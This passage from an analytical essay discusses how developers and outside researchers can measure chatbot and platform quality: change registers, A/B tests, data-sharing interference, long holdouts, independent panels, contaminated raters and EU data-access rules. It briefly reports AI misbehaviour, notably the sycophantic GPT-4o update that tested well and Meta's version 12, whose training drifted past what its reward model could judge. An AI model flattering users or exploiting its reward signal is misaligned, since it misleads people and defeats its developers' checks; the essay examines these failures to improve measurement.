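A useful check would be to look at the opening message of each conversation separately. If diversity fell only in later messages, people were probably reacting to the new model's answers. A fall in opening messages would suggest that people had changed what they used the chatbot for, or that different people were using it. Neither result would establish a feedback loop, since users can adapt to any new model.

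A better test would compare switches to models trained on recent user data with switches to models not trained on it. If diversity fell equally after both kinds of switch, training on users' data would be an unlikely cause. Outsiders rarely know enough about a model's training to make this comparison, but its developer does. The developer could also check whether users moved towards the particular ideas earlier users had favoured, as they would if the feedback loop existed.

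Other events around the time of the switches could also explain the results. Qiu and colleagues argue that rival companies did not launch models on the same dates, but the end of a school term could have changed who was using the site and what they asked about. They call the results early-stage evidence and recommend randomised experiments.

### A procedure for developers

A developer can do better than these outside researchers if it keeps a dated register of its changes. The register should cover new models, standing instructions, buttons, ranking rules, logging and filters. For each change, it should record when the change took effect, which users had it each day, and when, if ever, the company reversed it. It should also list outages, holidays and major news. Release software could create many entries automatically, so the register would not depend on designers reporting every change.

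Before testing a release, the analyst should choose one main signal and a bandwidth. With the Facebook estimates, for example, an analyst who chose the bandwidth afterwards could report an increase of either 64% or 102%.

The next step is to run the same break test on response rates. A jump in the number of ratings, like the one after the hypothetical chatbot's button moved, suggests that the measurement channel changed but does not prove it, because a much better model might also lead more people to leave a rating.

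The analyst should then check for breaks in the mix of users, devices, languages and tasks. To remove the effect of new users, the analyst can repeat the main test on people who used the product both before and after the change, much as Koren did with Netflix's earlier customers. This repeat test misses the opinions of people who left because of the change. If the mix of tasks shifted, the analyst can recalculate the later average using the earlier mix.

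Tests at dates with no product change show how often a break of the same size appears anyway. If the break at the release date is larger than the breaks at 99 such dates, the *p*-value is 1 in 100. Ganong and Jäger prove that this kind of test gives the correct rate of false alarms if the date of the real change is effectively random. The test also handles the smooth curve in the earlier example, because every date would show the same false kink and the release date would not stand out. But it can miss a real kink if the signal bends a lot at other times.

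The register shows which dates are free of changes, but some companies have very few such dates. Cursor releases new versions of Composer frequently, so it may have no unaffected period long enough for such a test.

Developers also need to allow for the number of tests they run. Checking ten signals at each of 12 releases makes 120 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about six would look significant even if no release had any effect. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.04%. A test that compares the release date with unaffected dates would need about 2,400 of those dates to reach that threshold, or more than six years of daily data. It is more practical to test one or two main signals per release and treat breaks in the others as leads to investigate.

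With the same correction, the two significant results for WildChat's most active users would no longer be significant. Their *p*-values were 3.0% and 3.5%, and the threshold for six tests is 0.8%. The correction is stricter than necessary when measures overlap, as these do, but it shows that the evidence is weak.

### Gradual rollouts and bundled releases

The procedure works best when a company makes one change for everyone at once, but companies often release features gradually to limit the damage from mistakes. Suppose a new button raises the share of positive ratings by 10 percentage points, and another tenth of users receive it each week for ten weeks. The overall share then rises by 1 point a week instead of 10 points at once.

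If the register records how many users had the button each week, the kink formula can in principle recover the effect. The slope of the ratings rises by 1 point a week and the slope of the rollout by 0.1 of all users a week, so the estimate is 1 / 0.1 = 10 points. But the estimate is easily distorted. If ratings were already levelling off, as in the earlier example, the false kink of −0.2 would reduce it to 8 points. The first users to get the button may also differ from the rest, perhaps because they volunteered or live in a particular country.

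Releasing two changes together can hide the effects of both. If a new button adds 8 percentage points to the share of positive ratings and a worse model released with it takes away 8, there is no break in the data. The developer might then conclude that both changes were harmless.

Overlapping changes hid each other's effects in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes in March and April 2026 led users to describe very different symptoms, depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic made one of these changes, an instruction to write less, on 16 April, only six days after fixing an earlier fault. It removed the instruction four days later because, in combination with other changes to the instructions, it had made the agent's code worse.

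Each change affected a different part of Claude Code's traffic on its own schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Separating the feedback by model and feature might have helped, but each group would have contained fewer reports, and an instruction that lasted only four days would have left little data for a before-and-after comparison.

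## Randomised tests inside the platform

A developer can avoid much of this investigation by running the old and new versions side by side in a randomised A/B test. Because assignment is random, holidays, outages and news affect both groups about equally. If both groups also have the same interface, logging and filters, a reliable difference in their ratings comes from the change in version.

A randomised test shows which version scores higher through the same measurement channel at the same time. The higher-scoring version may not be better, as OpenAI learned after the sycophantic GPT-4o tested favourably. It might also score lower in a different interface, after a full launch, or once users have had a year to get used to it.

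### Testing the model and the interface together

Suppose a developer replaces its chatbot's model and interface on the same day, and approval rises from 60% to 69%. To find out which change caused the increase, it randomly assigns users to the four combinations of old or new model and old or new interface.

| | Old interface | New interface | Effect of the new interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
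| New model | 62% | 69% | +7 points |
| Effect of the new model | +2 points | −1 point | |

The new model raises approval by 2 points in the old interface but lowers it by 1 point in the new one, the one people now use. A before-and-after comparison shows only the combined gain of 9 points, not this loss. If the developer had changed only the interface, approval would be 70%.

The *interaction* is the amount by which the model's effect changes when the interface changes:

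(69 − 70) − (62 − 60) = −3

If the two changes had simply added up, approval would have risen by 2 + 10 = 12 points. The interaction accounts for the difference:

9 = 2 + 10 − 3

An analyst who averaged the model's effect over both interfaces would report a half-point gain and might recommend a model that lowers approval in the current product.

Even this test doesn't prove that the new model's answers are worse in the new interface. Suppose the new interface asks for a rating whenever someone copies an answer, and the new model writes short answers that people read without copying. Its satisfied users are then asked for fewer ratings, so its share of positive ratings falls. Because the model can affect how often people are asked for a rating even when both groups use the same interface, the developer should also compare how many answers each group rates.

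Small effects take a lot of data to detect. With *n* ratings of each model, the standard error of the difference between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ is

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

The developer needs about 16,000 ratings of each model for the difference between 70% and 69% to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. If users rate 2% of answers, it needs about 800,000 answers from each model, and more if many ratings come from the same people.

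A company can get all four groups from two ordinary tests by assigning users to each test independently, but it can't examine every combination of tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Even 100 simultaneous tests make 4,950 pairs. A test of a new model and a test of a new way of collecting feedback are among the pairs most worth checking.

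### The 2020 Facebook experiment

A test becomes harder to interpret if the company changes one of the versions partway through, as Meta did during a study of the 2020 US election. That study, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), randomly gave some consenting users a feed with the newest posts first and left others on the usual algorithmic feed.

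The study ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platform, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that during the study, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithmic feed to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using a different Meta dataset, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

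A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could account for part of the difference between the feeds. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59.1, or about 41% lower. If the emergency changes had lowered that share by 24% throughout the study, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been 59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8, about 22% below the chronological feed's. If they applied only from 3 November, or 51 of the study's 91 days, it would have been about 32% below. In both cases, the algorithmic feed would still have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

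This calculation assumes that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed and that the 24% carries over to the measure used in the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of news outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, while the experiment's measure was posts by users with at least two reports against them. The 24% is also a before-and-after estimate with no comparison group. Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged at the time, in which case the changes reduced it by more than estimated.

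The emergency changes did not undo the random assignment of users to feeds, so the comparison stayed valid for the feeds Facebook ran during the study. Guess and colleagues had also cautioned that a different ranking system might have given different results.

The experiment showed that Facebook's algorithmic feed, with the emergency changes in place, contained less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed during those three months. Bagchi and colleagues showed that this feed was unusual, so the 40.9% is a poor estimate for ordinary times, but they did not show how large the difference would ordinarily have been. Science, which had published the experiment, added an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have affected its conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

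The experiment's data could reduce the uncertainty. If the gap between the two feeds widened after 3 November, the emergency changes would be a likely cause, although the election result might have affected the two feeds differently. A developer running a long test of a chatbot can reduce the same uncertainty if it records every change to both versions and reports the results for each period separately.

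Randomly assigning individuals also can't show what would happen if everyone switched. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, note that long-running tests of chronological feeds measure effects on readers, but not on their friends or the people who write the posts. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes the same problem when a company tests any recommender on a small share of its traffic. Few creators will change what they make to suit 1% of the audience, but many may do so after a full launch.

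### When both versions learn from the same data

The two groups can also affect each other through training. Many recommenders keep learning during a test, and companies often train both versions on everyone's reactions. With a share *p* of users on the new version, the training data are a mixture:

pooled data = *p* × (data from the new version) + (1 − *p*) × (data from the old version)

If either version served everyone, it would not learn from this mixture, so the test doesn't measure the *global treatment effect*, which is the difference between giving everyone the new version and giving everyone the old one. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

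Brennan and colleagues found signs of spillover between test groups in a test on a recommender with millions of users. In the treated countries, a new version promoted recently published content. Viewing of recent content also rose in countries that kept the old version, especially where tastes overlapped with those in the treated countries, probably because the old version had learned from the treated countries which new items people liked. This is a correlation between countries, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't rigorous proof.

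Shared data can even make the worse algorithm win a randomised test. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved this in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* for *bandit algorithms*, which repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. Their example is a website that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings.

Suppose company A satisfies 60% of its customers and company B satisfies 80%. A "greedy" algorithm tries each company once and then always recommends whichever has the better average so far. In 12% of cases (0.6 × 0.2), A's first customer is satisfied and B's is not. B's average is then zero and A's can never fall that low, so the algorithm recommends A forever.

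A more careful algorithm occasionally recommends a company at random, so it eventually discovers that B is better. Each random recommendation of A lowers its customers' satisfaction somewhat. In an A/B test with shared ratings, the greedy algorithm also learns about B from these trials, but its own customers don't receive the random recommendations, so it scores higher. If the website then launches the greedy algorithm for everyone, the random recommendations stop.

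Li and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total satisfaction lost by not always recommending the best company. With *T* as the number of customers, their results are:

| | Regret when running alone | Regret in a test with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | Grows in proportion to *T* | Stays below a fixed limit |
| Careful algorithm | Grows with log *T* | Still grows at least with log *T* |

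The test picks the wrong winner because the worse algorithm explores too little. It picks the right one when the worse algorithm explores too much, at least for the families of algorithms that Li and colleagues analysed.

They also propose a check that fits the way companies already release new versions. The company gradually moves more users to the version that appeared to win the test, and if average performance across all users falls, it should suspect that the test picked the wrong one. Their proofs assume that each version's quality stays fixed. In a real product, a seasonal fall in performance during the rollout could be mistaken for evidence of a wrong choice.

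A chatbot's developer avoids this problem by keeping both models fixed during the test. A company that retrains every few hours on users' reactions, as Cursor does with Composer, would have the problem if it pooled the reactions of both groups.

### Keeping the training data apart

To limit how much information passes between test groups, a company can train each version only on its own group's data. Each version then has less to learn from, and this hurts the smaller group more. The company can instead assign whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, so that little useful information passes between the groups. This makes the results less precise, and clusters are never fully separate. The company can also divide both users and items between the versions, but then each version has fewer items to recommend.

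In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, all three designs reduced the error. Dividing both users and items worked best in their main comparison and clustering worked least well, but how the designs compared depended on which two algorithms were tested. Switching everyone between versions at different times avoids mixing the groups, but a recommendation made by one version may lead to a purchase made under the other.

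Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes keeping all the data and weighting it. A separate model estimates the chance that each example came from the new version. The weight of an example in training the new version is

(chance that it came from the new version) / *p*

Suppose half the users get the new version and half get the old one. Long videos make up 60% of what the new version shows and 40% of what the old one shows, so they make up 50% of the pooled data. A long video has a 60% chance of having come from the new version, so its weight is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, while a short one gets 0.8. The weighted share of long videos is 50% × 1.2 = 60%, the same as the new version would have produced alone.

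Si compared four methods in simulated tests of two ways to rank short and long videos. The tests were meant to estimate how switching from one ranking to the other would affect the share of short videos people see. Si also tested two identical versions, where a sound method should falsely report a difference about 5% of the time.

| Training during the test | Average error | Spread between repeated tests | False alarms with identical versions |
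|---|---|---|---|
| On pooled data | 1.8 points | 0.2 points | 4% |
| None (models frozen) | 1.1 points | 0.1 points | 6% |
| On separate data | −0.3 points | 1.5 points | 94% |
| On weighted data | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 45% |

Separate training nearly removed the average error but produced a false alarm in almost every test. Two models that learn from different data end up different by chance, and everyone in a group shares that group's model. The standard calculation treats users as independent, so it greatly understates the uncertainty. Weighting had the same problem to a lesser degree, though its false alarm rates on the other two measures were much lower, at 9% and 11%. When only a fifth of users had the new version, the average error of separate training grew to −1.9 points, about as large as pooling's.

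These results make it hard to recommend one design for every case. A developer can at least check its chosen method first by running it repeatedly on two identical versions. If far more than 5% of those runs show a difference, the method's margins of error are too narrow.

### Effects that take months to appear

Most tests end long before users have finished adapting. Sigerson and colleagues say tests typically last between three days and three months, and cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most lasted two weeks or less. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a study of experiments at Microsoft, examines how users' learning changes the results. A *novelty effect* fades as people lose interest in something new, while a *primacy effect* occurs when people need time to get used to a change.

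On social media, workshop participants said, a change to the ranking can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady exponential rate, a test of *t* days detects this share of it:

1 − 2^(−*t*/30)

That is 15% after one week and 28% after two. Nobody has shown that chatbot users adapt at a similar pace, but if they do, Meta's seven-day tests of its AI characters could miss most of an effect on retention.

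Even when an effect grows or shrinks over time, the decision often stays the same. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, where the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. At Pinterest, badges that alert people to something new raised daily use by 7% at first and 2.5% in the long run. In a test of how many adverts to play on the music service Pandora, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

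Some effects do reverse, and the workshop participants thought this was more common when a change involved the quality of content. Most of the published examples are of this kind:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group | About 0.4% more posts viewed, and more activity by most measures, after 1 month | Less activity after 2 years |
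| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time up after 3 months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Bing deliberately made search results worse | More effort spent refining searches | Fewer return visits |

The Bing test shows why usage signals can mislead, since people may search more when they are struggling. Similarly, a chatbot that gives incomplete answers could receive more follow-up messages for a while.

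Participants generally considered reversals rare and thought they were overrepresented in published work because surprising results attract attention. But systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually reserve long tests for major changes and stop tests early if the results are very good or very bad. The Netflix figure covers only two months on a film service, so it offers limited reassurance about a chatbot that gradually leads people to expect flattery.

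In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) studied how people learn to notice or ignore adverts, depending on the quality of those they have seen before. Their model used short-term measurements to predict this slow learning, and its results led Google to halve the number of adverts in its mobile search.

Such predictions can fail once a team optimises for them. Suppose past tests show that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. A team could send everyone a notification every 7 days, which would raise the early figure without making the product more worth returning to. Early and late results from the same test can also share random errors, which makes the early figure seem more predictive than it is. One remedy is to split each test's users at random and use one half's early results to predict the other half's later results. Sigerson and colleagues conclude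 that companies still need at least a few long tests to check their predictions.

### Long-term holdouts

A company can keep a holdout group of users on an older version for months or years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that platforms such as Facebook also keep a group out of all their tests to measure the combined effect of many changes. He and his colleagues used Facebook's holdout group to study the effects of advertising over nine years.

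Twitter began keeping some users on a chronological feed in 2016. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2022 study found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. But Twitter kept changing its main feed during that time, so the figure reflects the combined effect of all its changes. If a chatbot developer kept some users on an old version and measured a 4-point gain among the rest after 12 releases, it would not know whether every release had helped or whether several good ones had hidden a bad one. Short tests of individual releases can help separate their effects, but those effects may not sum to the total gain.

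A developer running a long holdout also has to account for people who leave. Suppose it gives 1,000 users a frank chatbot and 1,000 a flattering one. At first, 80% approve of the frank version and 75% of the flattering one. Over the next year, 150 of the 250 people who dislike the flattering version leave, and nobody else leaves or changes their mind. Approval of the flattering version is now 750 out of 850, or 88%. The frank version is still at 80%, so the longer test has reversed a correct result. To avoid this, the developer should compare how many people leave each group and survey some of those who left.

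Holdouts are burdensome to run. For a chatbot, the developer must keep an old model in service, make it work with new features, and withhold improvements from the people in the holdout. In a product with 100 million users, a 1% holdout is a million people.

Keeping a group on an older version does more harm if that version is less safe. Facebook's group without some of its quality rules was more exposed to clickbait and to pages that exist mainly to show adverts. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes a more limited practice, in which the company leaves a small amount of rule-breaking content online for up to seven days to measure the effect of removing it. Meta does not delay removing severe violations such as images of child exploitation.

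A chatbot's developer could follow a similar rule by giving urgent safety fixes to everyone and running long tests only on less serious changes. Both groups would then get the urgent fixes, so the holdout could not measure their effects. Stopping a harmful test early also leaves companies with less evidence about how harm develops. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies have more long-term data on changes that seemed good than on changes that seemed bad, so they have to assume that their predictions work equally well for both.

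## Measurements that do not pass through the product

Both groups in an A/B test use the same buttons and logs, so their results share any bias those introduce. An anchor measurement avoids this by measuring the same quantity somewhere else, as the CDC's reports did for Google Flu Trends. No anchor is completely separate from the product, though, and a fault that affects both will go unnoticed.

### What an anchor shares with the product

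The most direct way to measure models outside the product is to give every new model the same set of prompts. A separate panel grades the answers under the same instructions each time, without knowing which model wrote them. A moved button or a broken log in the product can't affect the grades. But the developer probably took the prompts from its own traffic, so they reflect what the product encouraged people to ask at the time. They also go out of date. The developer can add newer prompts if the panel first grades one model's answers to both sets, which shows whether the new set is harder.

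Changing the grading instructions would spoil the comparison. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wants, and rate several answers. One of their guides calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". If OpenAI revised its view of how much warmth is appropriate, the ratings would change even if the answers did not. Panel members may also enjoy flattery as much as users do.

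A developer can also wait for the outcome that a rating was supposed to predict. Leest and colleagues cite fraud, which a company may confirm only after a customer disputes a payment, and loan default, which may come months after the lending decision. The developer of a coding assistant could check how often programmers undo its changes within 30 days. Such outcomes depend less on the interface than clicks do, but the company may record them in the same systems. In the streaming example, a failed database join could also make active subscribers look as if they had left. Leest and colleagues' method does not cover faults in the recorded outcomes. The product can also change the outcome directly, for example by making subscriptions harder to cancel.

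Surveys outside the product can reach people who have stopped using it or who never press its rating buttons. In the earlier example, 150 dissatisfied users left a flattering chatbot, which raised approval among the rest to 88%. If all 1,000 original users had answered a survey, it would still have shown 75% approval. But the product has shaped its former users' expectations too, and some people don't answer surveys.

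### Raters who use AI

Panels and surveys rely on people to form their own judgements. If raters ask a chatbot instead, their ratings may have the same biases as the model under test, especially if the chatbot is that model.

Some of OpenAI's raters have used AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. One admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Another said that people lose the job for it "all the time". A fourth person, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. These accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

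The best measurement comes from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their 712,930 submissions. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those.

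About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional AI detector does not check. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the assisted work, including all 60 submissions that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI.

The 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of the workers also regularly used other AI services, and the researchers could not see those histories. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. Self-reports also suggest modest use. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey on Prolific in which 73% of respondents said they did not use AI in their work there, and the rest reported only minor language revisions.

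The choice of recruitment platform may matter more than any precaution against AI use. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They suspected none of the 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse. Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, and the groups were small.

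The harm depends on how the contaminated ratings lean. Suppose honest raters prefer a new model in 60% of comparisons:

| Source of the other ratings | If they make up 1% | If they make up 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 59.9% | 59% |
| People who always pick the worse answer | 59.8% | 58% |
| A chatbot that always prefers the new model | 60.4% | 64% |

Random and spiteful ratings make a real improvement look smaller, while a biased chatbot can exaggerate an improvement or make one appear where there is none. At a rate of 1%, none of this matters much. But a few people account for most of the AI use, so a small permanent panel could have a far higher rate. For the same reason, Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking each worker's record across many studies as well as single responses.

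### The failure of version 12

Meta learned the value of a second measurement when one version of its AI characters failed. It trained its reward models on conversations from real users and from an internal test site, where contractors, researchers and content specialists chatted with the characters. Meta used reward models from both sources to compare each new version's answers with the previous version's. A win rate of 50% means the two versions score equally well.

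For version 12, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version higher in 70.7% of comparisons, above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. The reward model trained on internal traffic scored it higher in 43.7%. In the A/B test, engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, rose by 0.05%, and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised them by 4.47% and 18.2%, respectively.

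Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards answers unlike those the reward model had learned to judge, so its scores were no longer reliable. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because emoji use had already jumped in the successful version 11.

The disagreement works as an alarm because any real improvement should raise both scores. In simplified form:

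user-traffic score = real improvement + error₁

internal score = real improvement + error₂

gap = error₁ − error₂

For version 12 the gap was 27 percentage points. A gap that large suggests at least one score is wrong, but doesn't show which. It could also mean that the new version is better for one kind of conversation and worse for another. Meta could use its A/B test to settle the question. OpenAI faced a similar disagreement before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It trusted its A/B test over its testers, and the testers turned out to be right.

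Meta now treats a large gap as a warning and tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%. (Nie and colleagues also mention a 70% limit when describing how they select training examples.) Versions 13 to 15 stayed below 65%, and engagement grew again. This is weak evidence for the exact number because it rests on one failure and Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data at the same time. A ceiling may also hold back a version that really is much better.

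Neither check catches an error that both scores share. If error₁ and error₂ are equal, the gap is zero no matter how large they are. Meta's two sources were not fully independent, because both sets of conversations went through the same annotation process. If its annotators tended to prefer flattering replies, both reward models would have learned that preference, and a flattering version could have won 60% of comparisons on each.

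Meta's models of replies and thumbs-up mostly agreed with its main reward model, and their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. A developer that treated these scores as additional evidence would have felt more confident about launching the version that failed.

Meta also took its final criterion from its own platform, calling version 12 a failure because people did not engage with it more. If its excesses had kept people chatting longer, Meta would have counted it as a success. To find out whether engaging versions were also good for people, Meta would have needed something like a survey of current and former users, run outside its apps.

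### Recalibrating a product signal

Ratings arrive daily at almost no cost, while a panel is slow and expensive. A developer can combine them by using the panel to work out what the ratings currently mean. The panel needs to judge a random sample of recent answers from the product, because a fixed set of old prompts would not show how well the chatbot handles today's requests.

The formula for the share of positive ratings, *S*, becomes simpler when written as odds:

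*S* / (1 − *S*) = *k* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the share of answers that are good. The ratio *k* is the chance that a good answer gets a recorded thumbs-up, divided by the chance that a bad answer gets a recorded thumbs-down. The panel estimates *q*, so the developer can calculate *k* and use it until the next check.

In the chatbot example, the panel finds that 80% of answers are good (odds of 4) both before and after the button moves. The positive share rises from 57% (odds of 1.33) to 77% (odds of 3.33), so *k* rises from 0.33 to 0.83. Suppose the positive share then falls to 74% (odds of 2.85). With the new *k*, the odds of a good answer are 2.85 / 0.83 = 3.4, so about 77% of answers are good. With the old *k*, the developer would have calculated 90% and missed the decline.

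The panel's estimate has a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of answers it grades. For *q* near 80%, that is 4 percentage points with 400 answers and 2 points with 1,600. Comparing two checks takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall between them, the panel must grade about 2,800 answers each time.

The developer should repeat the check after any release that could affect the ratings, and also on a regular schedule, because *k* can drift as users and tasks change. With a fixed budget, more frequent checks mean smaller samples. Suppose the developer can afford 13,000 grades a year, and drift in *k* adds half a point of error to the estimate every week:

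| Time between checks | Answers per check | Margin of error | Drift before the next check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 3,250 | 1.4 points | 6.5 points | 7.9 points |
| 4 weeks | 1,000 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 1 week | 250 | 5.0 points | 0.5 points | 5.5 points |

Checking every four weeks gives the smallest total of these schedules. The developer can estimate its rate of drift from the first few checks and adjust the schedule. The margins cover only random sampling error, so they don't include the bias that a consistently too generous panel would add to every later estimate.

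### Access for outside researchers

A developer that runs all these checks itself can also keep the results private. Outsiders have lost some of the tools they used to examine platforms. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

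Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, which include harm to minors, elections and mental well-being. Researchers apply to a national regulator through an online portal, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Companies publish catalogues of their data, but the detailed rules on EUR-Lex also let researchers request data that the catalogues leave out.

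*Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, lists change logs among the required documentation. A log of changes to a dataset would help an outsider interpret a sudden jump in ratings. But it may not record that a designer moved the rating button, so a researcher should also ask for a dated list of interface changes.

Access has been slow. The process opened in October 2025, and by 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but received no data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). On 19 May the Commission met platforms and regulators to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In July it accepted X's plan for giving researchers access and allowed the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma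 X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026). By September the research organisation AlgorithmWatch was using approved access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

Researchers can apply for data only from services that the European Commission has designated as very large (European Commission, 2025). The Commission added ChatGPT to the list on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But it designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function as a "related system", but the question is open. If the Commission reads the law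 narrowly, researchers could be unable to get ratings of conversations without a search. A researcher studying flattery would also have to connect it to a systemic risk, and harm to mental well-being seems the most promising choice.

Designated companies must also publish yearly risk assessments and submit to independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, find these documents legalistic and hard to understand. An auditor could check whether a company keeps a register of product changes and whether it compares its ratings with an anchor, but a general review of safeguards may not cover either.

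### Experiments without the company's permission

Data access lets researchers observe a platform but not change it. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes running experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own apps, feeds and moderation services for real users. A research team could randomly assign volunteers to two versions of an app that differ only in where the "like" button is, then compare how often people press it. On a closed platform, only the owner can easily run that test.

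For chatbots, researchers could do something similar by building their own website around an openly available model. They could then measure how much moving a button can matter and whether it matters more for some tasks, but not how much a particular change at OpenAI or Meta mattered, because those companies have different users and interfaces.

### Disclosure of changes

Outsiders would have to guess less if companies announced major changes. Researchers often register their plans before an experiment, but Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, even afterwards. The public still does not know the timing and exact effects of most of Facebook's 63 emergency changes in 2020. A company that knows researchers are studying it could temporarily improve its algorithm to look better. Bagchi and colleagues call for consistent disclosure of major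 changes, and see the DSA and a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, as possible ways to support independent audits.

The rules now in force for frontier AI developers do not clearly require them to tell the public about a new rating button, logging rule or reward. California's SB 53 centres on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act centres on technical documentation and safety duties for general-purpose models. Neither is known to contain an explicit duty to disclose such changes publicly. A developer might have to record a major change to training in documents it keeps for regulators, but outside researchers would not normally see those.

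### Privacy and trade secrets

Conversations with a chatbot can be far more personal than clicks on videos. Contractors in Project Lily sometimes see a summary of the information ChatGPT has stored about a user, including where the person may live. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal details, but Cox quotes the company's warning that the filter can miss some. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. Sharing the same conversations with outside researchers would expose them to more people.

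Companies also have commercial reasons to object. The details of a reward could help rivals, and the filtering rules could help people manipulate ratings. The DSA process accounts for confidentiality and security, for instance by letting researchers work with data in a secure environment.

These objections are much stronger against some requests than others. To detect a platform effect, a researcher mostly needs daily counts of answers and ratings, broken down by model, device and type of task, along with the dates of product changes. None of that requires reading a conversation. The counts could still reveal how popular a new feature is, so a company might reasonably ask to publish them a few months late.

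Researchers do need the text to judge whether the answers were good. They can ask users to donate it, as Sehgal and colleagues did, which gives people a choice that Project Lily's users may not realise they have. But donors may differ from other users. Of 767 weekly ChatGPT users who had already donated their histories to an earlier study, only 425 agreed to share their Prolific records.
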